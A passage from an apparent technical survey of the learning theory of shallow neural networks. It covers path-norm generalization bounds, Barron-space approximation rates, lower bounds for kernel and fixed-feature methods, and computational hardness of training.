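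Rad_n ≤ 2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n).

E, Ma and Wu (2018) obtain the same constant in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks* and credit the bound to a 2015 paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro. Counting the constant coordinate separately would change ln(2d) to ln(2d + 2), which makes no practical difference. In their later paper on Barron space, E and colleagues prove the same bound for all functions with Barron norm at most Q, since the outer weights can be removed in the same way when the network is an average over infinitely many neurons. Song and colleagues extend the n^(−1/2) rate to their larger space, whose Fourier condition involves only the logarithm of the frequency.

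For Q = 5, d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, ln(2d) is 8.72 and the bound is 10 × 0.0187 ≈ 0.19, regardless of the network's width. If d were a thousand times larger, the bound would rise by only a third.

This number, 0.19, bounds the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new inputs. Suppose the targets lie between 0 and 1, the network clips its output to the same range, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss then changes no faster than the output, so the contraction step applies again. With 99% probability, the two losses differ by at most 2 × 0.19 ≈ 0.37, plus 0.007 for the confidence term. This guarantee is weak, because the loss cannot exceed 0.5 and always predicting 1/2 gives a loss of at most 0.125. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 2.8 million samples.

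The same calculation works with the roles of neurons and inputs swapped. In *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, Yang and Zhou (2023) approximate an infinitely wide network with m neurons drawn from it at random, and bound the largest error over all inputs in the unit ball. The random signs now multiply the neurons, and the maximum is over x instead of u. For ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1 (threshold included) and total weight 1, the expected value of the largest error is at most 2√2/√m.

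### An estimate that depends only on the target

The bound of 0.37 requires a network with path norm at most 5, and the path norm is known only after training. E, Ma and Wu borrow from numerical analysis the distinction between a posteriori bounds, which contain a norm of the computed solution (here the trained network), and a priori bounds, which instead contain a norm of the true solution (here the target f).

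To get an a priori bound they choose the network that minimizes

training loss + λ · path norm.

They show that with λ = 4√(2 ln(2d)/n), the mean squared error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most of order

‖f‖_B²/m + ‖f‖_B √(ln(2d)/n),

plus a term of order √(ln n/n). The theorem covers targets with values between 0 and 1 and treats any Barron norm below 1 as 1. Noise adds only logarithmic factors if large errors are rare enough. Extra width never hurts in this bound, because m appears only in the approximation term. Beyond a width of about ‖f‖_B √n, it no longer helps much either.

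The proof compares the fitted network with one that the learner never sees. E and colleagues first make the gap bound hold for all networks at once, by applying it to Q = 1, 2, 3 and so on and allowing each Q a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/Q². For every network, the expected loss is then at most

training loss + λ · (path norm + 1) + small terms.

The penalty thus covers the possible gap, and the quantity that the learner minimizes is itself an upper bound on the expected loss, apart from the constant λ and the small terms. Its minimum is no larger than its value at any other network of the same width. The approximation theorem supplies a good one, with squared error at most 3‖f‖_B²/m and path norm at most 2‖f‖_B. Inserting these values gives

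3‖f‖_B²/(2m) + 2λ(2‖f‖_B + 1) + small terms.

The penalty weight λ depends only on d and n, so the learner can choose it without knowing ‖f‖_B.

The estimation error contains √(ln d) instead of the √d in Barron's 1994 bound. *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks* (Klusowski and Barron, 2016) gave an intermediate result. For smoother neurons and a width of about √n, it proved a rate of (ln d/n)^(1/3), which is also logarithmic in d but decreases more slowly with n.

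E and colleagues then trained networks of 10,000 neurons with and without the penalty. One task was to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 color images, and the other was to separate the MNIST handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The last column gives the quantity that controls the a posteriori bound.

| Data and samples | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
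| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | no | 100% | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | no | 100% | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 |

Without the penalty, the path norm also grew as the networks became wider, but it stayed almost constant when the penalty was included, as the theory predicts. The penalized networks also depended much less on the size of the random initial weights.

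### The best possible rates

The a priori estimate gives a squared error of order n^(−1/2). The best possible exponent is slightly larger. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, work with the Radon-type norm, which measures a function's folds directly. Their learner sees values of f on the unit ball with Gaussian noise and picks the best-fitting function whose norm is at most a given constant. Its mean squared error is of order

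n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)),

apart from logarithms, and they prove that no method has a better exponent over the whole class.

Their estimator corresponds to training with weight decay, a common method that adds a multiple of (a² + |w|²)/2 for each neuron to the training loss, where |w| is the Euclidean length of w. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by it leaves the neuron unchanged, and the smallest value of (a² + |w|²)/2 under such rescaling is |a||w|. At the global minimum, weight decay is therefore equivalent to a path-norm penalty with Euclidean lengths, but training may not reach that minimum.

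The exponent follows from the metric entropy behind the sharp approximation rate. Specifying a function in the class to accuracy ε takes about ε^(−2d/(d+3)) bits. Each sample, with noise of size 1, gives about ε² bits for distinguishing two functions at distance ε. So n samples are enough once nε² reaches about ε^(−2d/(d+3)), which gives a squared error ε² of about n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

The table shows how many times more samples it takes to divide the squared error by ten. The last column is for functions whose values and slopes are bounded but which satisfy no Barron condition. For these functions, Yang and Zhou give an optimal rate of n^(−2/(d+2)).

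| Inputs d | Exponent (d+3)/(2d+3) | Samples for a tenth of the squared error | Same, for functions of bounded slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 18 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.565 | 59 times | 10^6 times |
| 100 | 0.507 | 93 times | 10^51 times |
| 3,072 | 0.5002 | 99.8 times | 10^1537 times |

The exponent exceeds 1/2 by 3/(4d + 6). At d = 100 and n = 50,000, this reduces the error by about 8% compared with n^(−1/2), which is less than the effect of the constants and logarithms that the theorem omits. For high-dimensional inputs, n^(−1/2) is therefore practically the limit. The L2 error then falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

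Very smooth functions are easier to learn than the Radon-type space as a whole, because that space also contains rough functions that vary in only a few directions. Parhi and Nowak cite an optimal rate that approaches n^(−2/3) as d grows for functions with d + 1 square-integrable derivatives, all of which belong to the space.

Other network types reach similar rates. Yang and Zhou show that two-layer ReLU networks attain the optimal exponent when both their width and weights are limited. When only the weights are limited and the width may exceed the number of samples, they prove a rate of n^(−1/2). For a class of sparse convolutional networks, their exponent is (d+3)/(3d+3), which tends to 1/3 as d grows. Ma and Yang prove that deep ReLU networks learn functions in the spectral Barron space at the optimal rate. The approximation exponent for that space is 1/2 + s/d, so the entropy argument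 gives a squared error of n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)), or n^(−0.505) for d = 100 and s = 1.

### Classification with Barron boundaries

A classifier's target jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes, so the target has no finite Barron norm. E, Ma and Wu avoid the jump by estimating the probability f(x) that x has label 1, and predicting 1 wherever the estimate is at least 1/2. This classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most twice the average absolute error of the estimate. If f is a Barron function, this excess is of order n^(−1/4) for n samples.

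If the labels are certain, f jumps between the classes. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) shows that a Barron function can still be at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other if and only if the classes are a positive distance apart. A function of Barron norm Q has slope at most Q, so it needs a distance of at least 2/Q to rise from −1 to 1.

Caragea and colleagues allow the classes to touch and put the condition on the boundary instead. They divide the cube into boxes. In each box the boundary must be the graph of a function b with a finite Fourier constant, so that, for example, x belongs to class 1 when x_d ≥ b(x_1, …, x_(d−1)). A ReLU network with three hidden layers can approximate b and then compare it with x_d. With N neurons, the error in approximating b is at most of order 1/√N, so the network misclassifies only inputs within about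 that distance of the boundary. If the probability that an input lies within a given distance of the boundary is proportional to that distance, the error rate is also of order 1/√N. Choosing the network with the fewest errors on n correctly labeled samples gives an error rate of order d^(3/4) n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The optimal rate for this problem is faster. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*, show that it is n^(−(d+2)/(3d+2)), or about n^(−1/3) in high dimension, and that deep networks nearly attain it by minimizing the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the number of errors. With N neurons, the approximation error is roughly 1/√N and, when the labels contain no noise, the estimation error is roughly N/n. The two are equal at N = n^(2/3), where both are n^(−1/3).

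The rate improves further when few inputs lie near the boundary. García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, assume that an input falls within distance ε of the boundary with probability at most Cε^γ. The approximation error is then N^(−γ/2), and the same balance gives an error rate of

n^(−γ/(2+γ)),

apart from a logarithm. The exponent is 1/3 for γ = 1, 1/2 for γ = 2 and 5/6 for γ = 10. An earlier bound for boundaries with ordinary smoothness also used a margin condition, but its exponent tends to zero as d grows. For d = 784, γ = 2, two derivatives and exact labels, it is 0.005. García and Petersen tested their prediction on problems with 3, 50 and 784 inputs, the largest built from MNIST images. The test error fell at close to the predicted rate as n and γ increased.

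Petersen and Voigtlaender point out that the class of classifiers defined by the sign of a Barron function cannot be learned from samples. For any finite set of points and any labels, some smooth function has the right sign at every point. Dividing that function by a large number makes its Fourier constant as small as desired without changing the signs. A small norm therefore restricts a classifier only when combined with a margin condition, such as a minimum absolute value for the function or a limit on the probability of points near the boundary.

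### Noisy indirect measurements

Weight limits also help when the data describe f only indirectly. Suppose we know a car's position g to within δ at every moment and want to find its speed f. An error in g that oscillates with height δ and frequency k changes the computed speed by up to kδ, which can be large even if δ is tiny. A network that fits the measurements of g too closely reproduces such oscillations. This is an example of an ill-posed inverse problem, in which one must recover f from noisy data about A(f) for a known operator A.

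Wang, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Shallow Neural Network Yields Regularization for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, control this instability through the width of the network. Their algorithm fits networks of increasing width, with bounded weights, and stops as soon as A applied to the network matches the data to within τδ, for a fixed τ > 1. The networks converge uniformly to the solution f as δ goes to zero if A is continuous, different functions always give different data, and f is a Barron function whose total weight is below a known limit.

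The theorem also limits the width. Some network of width m approximates both f and its slopes with an error of order m^(−1/2). If an error of e in the function changes the data by at most a constant multiple of e^θ, this network matches the exact data with an error of order m^(−θ/2). Once that error is below (τ − 1)δ, the network matches the noisy data to within τδ, so the algorithm stops at or before this width. The width is therefore at most of order δ^(−2/θ). For θ = 1, reducing δ tenfold raises this bound a hundredfold. The convergence proof gives no rate because it only rules out other limits. When the total weight of f is unknown, Wang and colleagues add a penalty.

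### What the bounds leave unexplained

At realistic sample sizes, the bounds are too loose to explain why trained networks generalize. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalized network had a path norm of 0.14√n. The a posteriori bound, with its full constant, multiplies this by 4√(2 ln(2d)/n) ≈ 16.7/√n. The resulting bound on the gap between training and population loss is at least 2.3, although the loss cannot exceed 0.5. The measured training and test accuracies differed by half a percentage point. In the a priori estimate, the term 2λ(2‖f‖_B + 1) is 1.6 for ‖f‖_B = 5 and n = 50,000, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 13 million samples.

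Error can fall faster with the number of samples n than the bounds guarantee, partly because the bounds cover the worst function of a given norm. E and colleagues trained two-layer networks to learn a single ReLU neuron, a function of norm 1, and measured how fast the error fell as n grew. The decay exponents were 1.18, 1.23 and 1.02 for 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, about twice the guaranteed 1/2.

A deeper problem is that the norm did not predict which networks would do well. The unpenalized CIFAR-10 network had a path norm about 400 times larger than the penalized one, yet its test accuracy was only 2.4 points lower. On MNIST the unpenalized network did better. Most practitioners train without a path-norm penalty and rely on implicit regularization, the tendency of the training procedure itself to favor good solutions. E, Ma and Wu's theorem covers only the penalized network, which they call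 the most unsatisfactory aspect of their result.

One candidate explanation is that gradient descent with large steps can settle only at flat minima, where the loss changes slowly in every direction. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves that flat solutions generalize, but at a rate that deteriorates exponentially with the dimension d, so flatness alone is not enough in high dimension. Flat solutions can contain neurons with very large weights that are active on only a few inputs near the edge of the domain. These neurons hardly affect the flatness of the loss, but a path-norm penalty counts their full weight.

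No one knows the Barron norm of the functions that matter in practice, such as the one that assigns a label to a photograph. The bounds show what follows if the norm is small, but no one can confirm this from samples alone. The bounds also require independent samples from the distribution of inputs on which the network will be used. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Long and Han (2023) call the failure of this condition distribution mismatch and identify it as the main reason sample bounds are harder to prove in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning.

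## Why methods with fixed features fall behind

The upper bounds for networks matter more if simpler methods cannot match them. Polynomials, splines and kernel methods all approximate a target by a weighted sum

c_1 h_1(x) + … + c_m h_m(x),

in which the functions h_j, called features, are the same for every target and only the coefficients c_j adapt. A two-layer network adapts its neurons as well. On Barron's class of 1993, networks reach an L2 error of order m^(−1/2), and he proved that no choice of m fixed features can guarantee an error below the order of m^(−1/d).

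### Barron's lower bound

The Kolmogorov width W_m of a class of functions measures how well weighted sums of m fixed features can approximate the class. The worst-case error of a set of features is its error on the function in the class that its weighted sums approximate worst. W_m is the smallest worst-case error over all possible choices of m features. The features can be chosen with full knowledge of the class, but they cannot depend on the target function.

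The class here contains the functions whose Fourier constant is at most C on the cube [0, 1]^d, where each frequency ω counts with the largest value of |ω·x| on the cube. For inputs distributed uniformly on the cube, Barron proved that

W_m ≥ κ (C/d) m^(−1/d),

where κ is a universal constant of at least 0.0046. His upper bound for networks on the same class is 2C/√m, so networks have the better exponent from d = 3 on.

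The proof uses the waves cos(2πk·x), where k is a list of d non-negative whole numbers. Any two different waves are orthogonal on the cube. We take 2m of these waves, rescale each to L2 norm 1, and project them onto the set of all weighted sums of the m features. This set has an orthonormal basis of at most m functions, and the squared inner products of each basis function with all the waves add up to at most 1. The squared norms of the 2m projections therefore add up to at most m, so their average is at most 1/2. This means that for at least one wave, every weighted sum of the features has a squared L2 error of at least 1/2.

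If the entries of k add up to at most M, the wave's Fourier constant is at most 2πM, so multiplying the wave by C/(2πM) puts it in the class. Before scaling, the wave has L2 size 1/√2, and its approximation error with the fixed features is at least 1/√2 of that size. The error after scaling is therefore at least C/(4πM). For fixed d, the number of such waves grows like M^d, so an M of order d · m^(1/d) is enough to supply 2m of them.

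With 100 inputs and M = 5, there are 96 million waves. Any fixed set of 48 million features therefore has an error of at least 0.016C on one of them, while a network with 48 million neurons has an error of at most 0.0003C on every function in the class. To reduce the worst error to 0.001C, a network needs at most 4 million neurons, and a fixed set needs more than 10^51 features. In discussing Barron's comparison, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002), in *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*, point out that a network has more parameters than neurons. Here the network has at most 408 million parameters, still far fewer than 10^51.

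The bound concerns the worst function in the class, a wave that depends on the chosen features. If the features happen to include the target wave, they approximate it exactly.

### From features to kernels

A kernel method can use infinitely many features, so Barron's bound for m fixed features does not apply to it directly. But with n samples, the standard kernel predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions k(x, x_1), …, k(x, x_n), one for each training input. These functions do not depend on the labels, so the bound applies with n in place of m. For every kernel and every set of n inputs, some function in the class has an error of at least κ(C/d)n^(−1/d), even if the labels contain no noise. A network fitted with a penalty on total weight also needs at most n neurons to fit n samples, as Bach notes, but which neurons it uses depends on the labels.

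E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, limit the norm instead of the number of features. They take all functions of norm at most t in an RKHS and look for the function of Barron norm at most 1 that lies farthest from this set. For the kernels they consider, its distance is at least

c_d t^(−4/(d−7)),

where c_d is a positive constant that depends on d. With 100 inputs, halving this bound takes a norm 10 million times larger. A network halves its guaranteed error with four times as many neurons and the same path norm.

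The kernels of these methods include the random feature kernel, for networks that keep their random inner weights and train only the output weights, and certain neural tangent kernels (NTKs). An NTK describes a very wide network, scaled so that each weight barely moves during training. The network's output then changes almost linearly with the weights, and its derivatives with respect to the weights at the random starting point act as fixed features.

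The proof reduces the problem to Kolmogorov width. A kernel has orthonormal eigenfunctions u_1, u_2, … with decreasing eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, and a function Σ a_i u_i has squared RKHS norm Σ a_i²/λ_i. If the norm is at most t, the part of the function outside the span of the first n eigenfunctions has L2 size at most t√λ_(n+1). All functions with norm at most t are therefore close to weighted sums of the same n features. But for any n fixed features, some Barron function is not close to any weighted sum of them.

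E and Wojtowytsch combine eigenvalues for inputs on a sphere with Barron's bound for the cube, which applies to his Fourier class, and that class is not contained in the ReLU Barron space. Their conclusion also follows from a proof that stays on the cube and in the ReLU space. If k(x, x) is at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so λ_n is at most 1/n, and functions of kernel norm t lie within t/√n of the span of n fixed features. The norm a ReLU network needs to represent a wave is proportional to the wave's squared frequency, so the Kolmogorov n-width of the Barron unit ball is at least of order n^(−2/d), with a constant that depends on d. If n is chosen so that t/√n is half of this width, some function in the Barron unit ball is at a distance of at least order t^(−4/(d−4)) from every function of kernel norm t, which is slightly stronger than the published bound. The argument covers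 every bounded kernel, including the NTK of a network whose initial weights are bounded.

The Barron function that is hardest to approximate may change with t, but E and Wojtowytsch also construct a single function that is hard to approximate for arbitrarily large t. They add up the poorly approximated functions for a rapidly growing sequence of norms, with shrinking weights. For any γ above 4/(d − 7), the error on this sum exceeds t^(−γ) for arbitrarily large t. Every Barron function belongs to some RKHS, since Barron space is a union of such spaces, but no RKHS with a bounded kernel contains them all.

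### One neuron

The simplest hard target for fixed-feature methods is a single ReLU neuron σ(w·x) with |w| = 1. On the unit ball, with weights measured by Euclidean length, its Barron norm is 1 in every dimension. But Bach observes that it generally lies outside the RKHS of a kernel whose neurons point in all directions.

When the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, we can calculate how well fixed features approximate such a neuron. Averaged over all directions w, the best features are the spherical harmonics, which play the role of waves on a sphere, taken in order of increasing degree. With 100 inputs, the constant accounts for 32% of the neuron's squared size, the linear functions for 50%, degree 2 for another 16%, degree 4 for only 1.3% and degree 6 for only 0.4%. The other odd degrees contribute nothing. But the number of harmonics grows quickly with degree, from 5,049 at degree 2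 to 4.4 million at degree 4 and 1.6 billion at degree 6.

| Fixed features, or samples for a kernel method | Smallest possible error, relative to the neuron's L2 size |
|---|---|
| 101 | 0.42 |
| 5,150 | 0.15 |
| 4.4 million | 0.09 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.07 |

These errors are root mean squares over w, so for any choice of features, some direction w has an error at least this large. Halving the error from 0.15 takes about 300,000 times as many samples.

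Covering degree k takes about d^k/k! features. With 1,000 inputs, degree 4 alone has 42 billion harmonics. The number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows as a power of d, and the power rises as the permitted error falls. If the relative error must shrink in proportion to 1/d, the growth becomes exponential in d. For a network with a penalty on total weight, Bach's bound on the excess error for learning a single neuron is of order √(d/n), so the number of samples grows only in proportion to d at any fixed accuracy. His bound assumes that the learner finds the best network.

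Wu and Long (2021), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks…*, prove that any single neuron can serve as a target function that separates networks from random features. For smooth neurons, they find that the gap is negligible unless the inner weights grow polynomially with d. A smooth neuron with moderate weights is nearly a low-degree polynomial on the sphere, because w·x is typically about 1/√d there, and a modest number of features can represent such polynomials. For nonsmooth neurons, they find that the gap does not depend on the size of the weights. For the ReLU without a threshold, this is because multiplying the weights by a positive constant only multiplies the output by the same constant.

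### Functions of a few directions

Bach's 2017 paper extends the single-neuron example to functions f(x) = φ(w·x), with any suitable φ in place of the ReLU. The total-weight norm of f equals the norm of φ as a function of one variable, so it does not grow with d. If f depends on s directions, its norm equals that of the corresponding function of s variables, and the learner does not need to know the directions.

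Kernel norms lack this property because, as the tent showed, they penalize weight concentrated on a few neurons. A total weight of 1 spread evenly over a fraction p of the neurons can have a squared RKHS norm as large as 1/p. A function that depends on only one direction needs only neurons along that direction, and these make up a fraction of all neurons that shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows.

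The effect appears even for linear functions. On the sphere, Bach finds that v·x with |v| = 1 has a total-weight norm of at most 2 and a kernel norm of order √d. More generally, a function φ(v·x) has a total-weight norm that does not depend on d if φ has two bounded derivatives. The kernel space can exclude such a function even when φ has about d/2 derivatives, so depending on only one direction does not reduce the smoothness the kernel requires.

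For targets with bounded slope that depend on s unknown directions, Bach bounds the excess error of the total-weight method by a multiple of

√d · n^(−1/(s+3)),

apart from a logarithm. For the kernel method, he obtains only n^(−1/(d+3)), the same as for functions without any such structure. With 100 inputs and two relevant directions, halving the first bound takes 32 times as many samples and halving the second takes 10^31 times as many. If the relevant directions also involve only a few of the input variables, a penalty on the absolute values of the inner weights replaces the factor √d with a power of ln d. The number of variables can then exceed the number of samples.

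### The case for kernels

Bach's estimator is hard to compute. To add a neuron, it must search all directions for the one that best matches the remaining error, and this problem is NP-hard for the ReLU. Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm that preserves his bounds. A kernel method solves a convex problem with n unknowns and reaches the exact optimum. It can also replace the kernel with m randomly drawn neurons and fit only their output weights, which adds an error of order 1/√m. Drawing neurons at random and then penalizing their total weight does not give an efficient way to achieve Bach's bounds, because in general it takes exponentially many draws to include neurons near the right directions.

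Kernel methods also have rates whose exponent does not depend on the dimension when the target has a moderate norm in the RKHS. For linear functions, Bach's bounds are of order √(d/n) for the total-weight method and d/√n for the kernel method, so both fall as n^(−1/2). The RKHS of the ReLU kernel contains all functions with slightly more than d/2 bounded derivatives, although their norms may be large. The lower bounds apply to the worst function in a class, and the target in a practical problem may be much easier.

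In the scaling that leads to the NTK, gradient descent on a network stays close to the path of the kernel method throughout training, so the network shares the kernel's limits however wide it is. E and Wojtowytsch point out that the Barron norm becomes infinite in this scaling as the width grows. Training both layers is therefore not enough to gain the advantage of adaptive neurons, since the inner weights also have to move far enough.

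A kernel does not have to stay fixed either. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) uses a kernel method to learn multi-index models, which are functions of a few unknown directions. Barron's lower bound does not apply to a method that uses the labels to choose its kernel.

### Learned features under every input distribution

Earlier proofs that networks trained by gradient methods beat fixed features all assumed a particular input distribution, such as a Gaussian one. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removes this assumption for a classification problem. The dimension complexity of a class of classifiers is the smallest number of fixed features whose weighted sums can match the sign of every classifier in the class at every input. Feldman and colleagues had asked earlier in 2026 whether a natural network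 that learns a class under every input distribution must take time at least proportional to the class's dimension complexity. Barzilai proved that it need not.

The inputs consist of q blocks of q² bits. Each block has a hidden rule, which requires certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. The dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cq) for a constant c > 0. Barzilai's algorithm trains a two-layer ReLU network to an expected classification error of at most ε in a time of at most

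exp(O(q^(2/3) log²(q/ε))).

Training has two stages. The first takes a single gradient step on the inner weights, using only the signs of the gradient, and adds random noise to the thresholds. For a few neurons, the noise happens to switch the neuron on for a small group of positive examples and off for all others. The step then raises the weight of every bit value that occurs in the group. On a new block, the neuron's input then falls by one for each bit value that none of those examples had. If all the examples in the group satisfy the block's rule, these bit values include every violation of the rule. The second stage keeps these neurons and fits the output weights, which is a convex problem.

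Such neurons rarely arise by chance, so the network must be very wide. Larger groups of examples make suitable counters easier to find in theory but rarer among the random neurons, while smaller groups require more complicated combinations of counters. Balancing these two difficulties gives the exponent 2/3.

The network has a separate group of neurons for each block, so its design already encodes which bits belong together. The gap also opens slowly, since with all unspecified constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the running time falls below 2^q only when there are hundreds of millions of blocks.

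## Whether training finds the good network

Barron's theorem guarantees that a good network of width m exists, and E, Ma and Wu's a priori estimate assumes that the learner has found the network with the lowest penalized loss. Neither result includes an algorithm that finds such a network in reasonable time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm exists for some targets. Gradient descent provably works for others, though many of the guarantees are for infinitely wide networks.

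### Adding neurons to a convex problem

In Bach's convex formulation, the learner minimizes the training loss over all functions whose total weight is at most Q. The conditional gradient (Frank–Wolfe) method solves such problems by minimizing, at each step, a linear approximation of the loss at the current function f. A linear function on a convex set reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners of this set are single neurons with output weight Q or −Q.

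For the squared loss, the best corner is the neuron that correlates most strongly with the residuals g_i = y_i − f(x_i), the parts of the labels that f does not yet explain. With the threshold included in the weight vector v, the algorithm maximizes

|g_1 σ(v·x_1) + … + g_n σ(v·x_n)|

over all v of a fixed length. At step t it multiplies f by 1 − 2/(t + 1) and adds the new neuron with output weight ±2Q/(t + 1).

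If the neurons take values between −1 and 1 and the loss is half the mean squared error, the loss after t steps exceeds its minimum by at most 8Q²/(t + 1). For Q = 5, the gap falls to 0.01 within 20,000 steps, whatever the dimension d. The greedy construction in the proof of Barron's theorem is very similar, but it starts from a known target instead of samples.

### Why the next neuron is hard to find

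Each step requires a non-convex search for the best neuron among infinitely many. Bach shows how hard this search is for step neurons. Suppose that half of the n residuals are +1 and half are −1. A step neuron is active on one side of a hyperplane, and the residuals on that side sum to (n/2)(1 − 2e), where e is the hyperplane's error rate in separating positive residuals from negative ones. Finding the best neuron therefore means finding the best linear classifier.

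Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in 2009 that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some hyperplane classifies with 1% errors from data on which every hyperplane makes at least 49% errors. Finding a good linear classifier is therefore NP-hard too, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The best sum is at least 0.49n in the first case and at most 0.01n in the second, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fortieth of the best value unless P = NP.

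For ReLU neurons, the sum is linear in v while the same inputs stay active, so the search is easy for any one division of the inputs into active and inactive. But a hyperplane can divide 1,000 points with ten coordinates in up to 5 × 10^23 ways. Bach restates the problem geometrically. The inputs with positive residuals, each multiplied by its residual, generate one zonotope, and those with negative residuals generate another. The best neuron corresponds to the point of one zonotope farthest from the other. The distance from a point to a convex set is easy to compute, but the maximum is at a corner, and zonotopes in high dimension have enormous numbers of corners.

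An approximate search would be enough if it always came within a constant factor κ of the best neuron, because the final loss would then be no worse than the best loss with total weight Q/κ. The hardness result rules out such a guarantee for step neurons in the worst case. Bach also tried convex relaxations, which replace the search with an easier problem, but the ones he found need a number of samples exponential in d.

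*Global Convergence of Frank Wolfe on One Hidden Layer Networks* (2020) shows that the search becomes easier when d is relatively large. It also shows that the training problem gets closer to convex as the network widens, because the sum of many sets of similar size is nearly convex. This does not guarantee that gradient methods reach the minimum.

### Networks that gradient descent cannot learn

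The NP-hardness result concerns arbitrary data, but the labels a learner sees may come from a small network. Learning from such labels is still hard when the inputs are arbitrary, because encrypted messages can be encoded as training data for a small network, and a fast learner would break the encryption. Theorists therefore studied inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution.

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, study algorithms that use the labels only through averages of y · g(x). The algorithm chooses each function g and receives the average to within a set tolerance. Gradient descent on the squared loss is one such algorithm, because its gradient depends on the labels only through these averages. They prove that, to learn two-layer ReLU or sigmoid networks of width m, any such algorithm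 needs at least d^(c ln m) averages for some constant c > 0, even with a tolerance as small as d^(−c ln m).

The hard networks each use k = log_2 m of the d inputs. Each network has one neuron for every pattern of k signs, and each neuron's output weight is the product of the signs in its pattern. Networks that use different sets of inputs are orthogonal. With d = 1,000 and m = 1,024, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 such networks.

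The rest of the argument resembles Barron's lower bound for fixed features. If the networks are scaled to L2 size 1, then for any g of size 1, the squared inner products of g with all the networks add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² of the networks have an inner product above τ with g. With τ = 0.001, one average therefore rules out at most a million candidates, and finding the right one takes about 2.6 × 10^17 averages.

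The theorem covers gradient descent on any network of polynomial size, including under the NTK scaling or with noise added to the gradient. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent on individual samples, which can in principle simulate every polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for that method would prove P ≠ NP.

### Networks that no fast algorithm can learn

The hardness result in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) applies to every polynomial-time algorithm but relies on an unproved assumption. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels contain Gaussian noise, which can be as small as any fixed inverse power of d. If a polynomial-time algorithm could learn all two-layer ReLU networks of some width growing faster than √(d ln d), even if it did only slightly better than always predicting the average, then a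 quantum computer could estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any d-dimensional lattice, to within a factor polynomial in d, in polynomial time. The assumption, which cryptographers believe, is that no quantum computer can do this.

The hard target is a zigzag φ(γ w·x) that varies along a single hidden direction w, where φ has period 1 and γ is at least 2√d. If an estimate of w is off by more than about 1/γ, its predictions are out of phase with the labels. Among polynomially many samples, |w·x| is at most of order √(ln d), so the data cover about √(d ln d) folds of the zigzag. A network with one neuron per fold computes the zigzag exactly on that range, which explains the width in the theorem.

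The target's Barron norm is only moderately large. For d = 100 and γ = 20, the zigzag has 40 folds per unit of w·x, and the slope jumps by 40 at each fold, for a total of 12,800 on the interval from −4 to 4. For larger d, this total grows roughly in proportion to d. A polynomial number of samples is therefore enough to determine the function, and the difficulty is entirely computational. A Barron norm polynomial in d does not guarantee that a function can be learned in polynomial time.

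Li and colleagues leave open whether specialized algorithms can succeed when the noise is exponentially small. Such algorithms exist for a single cosine neuron, but they fail under ordinary noise. For networks with two hidden layers, earlier work showed that learning is hard even without noise, again under cryptographic assumptions.

### Training as a moving distribution

In practice, people seldom add neurons one at a time. They start from m random neurons and move all the parameters together down the gradient of the loss. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, treat each neuron as a particle with position θ = (a, w, b) and write the network as the plain average of its neurons. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the mean-field limit, training moves a probability distribution of particles. For the squared loss, a particle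 at θ has velocity −∇V(θ), where

V(θ) = E[(f(x) − f*(x)) a σ(w·x + b)],

f is the current network and f* is the target. The value V(θ) is the rate at which the loss changes when the network gains a little of the neuron θ.

This motion is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent on distributions with the size of a change measured by how far the probability mass moves. The loss is convex in the distribution, but the flow can still stop before it reaches a global minimum. It stops when the gradient of V is zero at every neuron in the distribution, whereas a global minimum also requires V to be nonnegative at every other possible neuron. For example, if every neuron starts with a = 0, w = 0 and b = 0, none of them ever moves.

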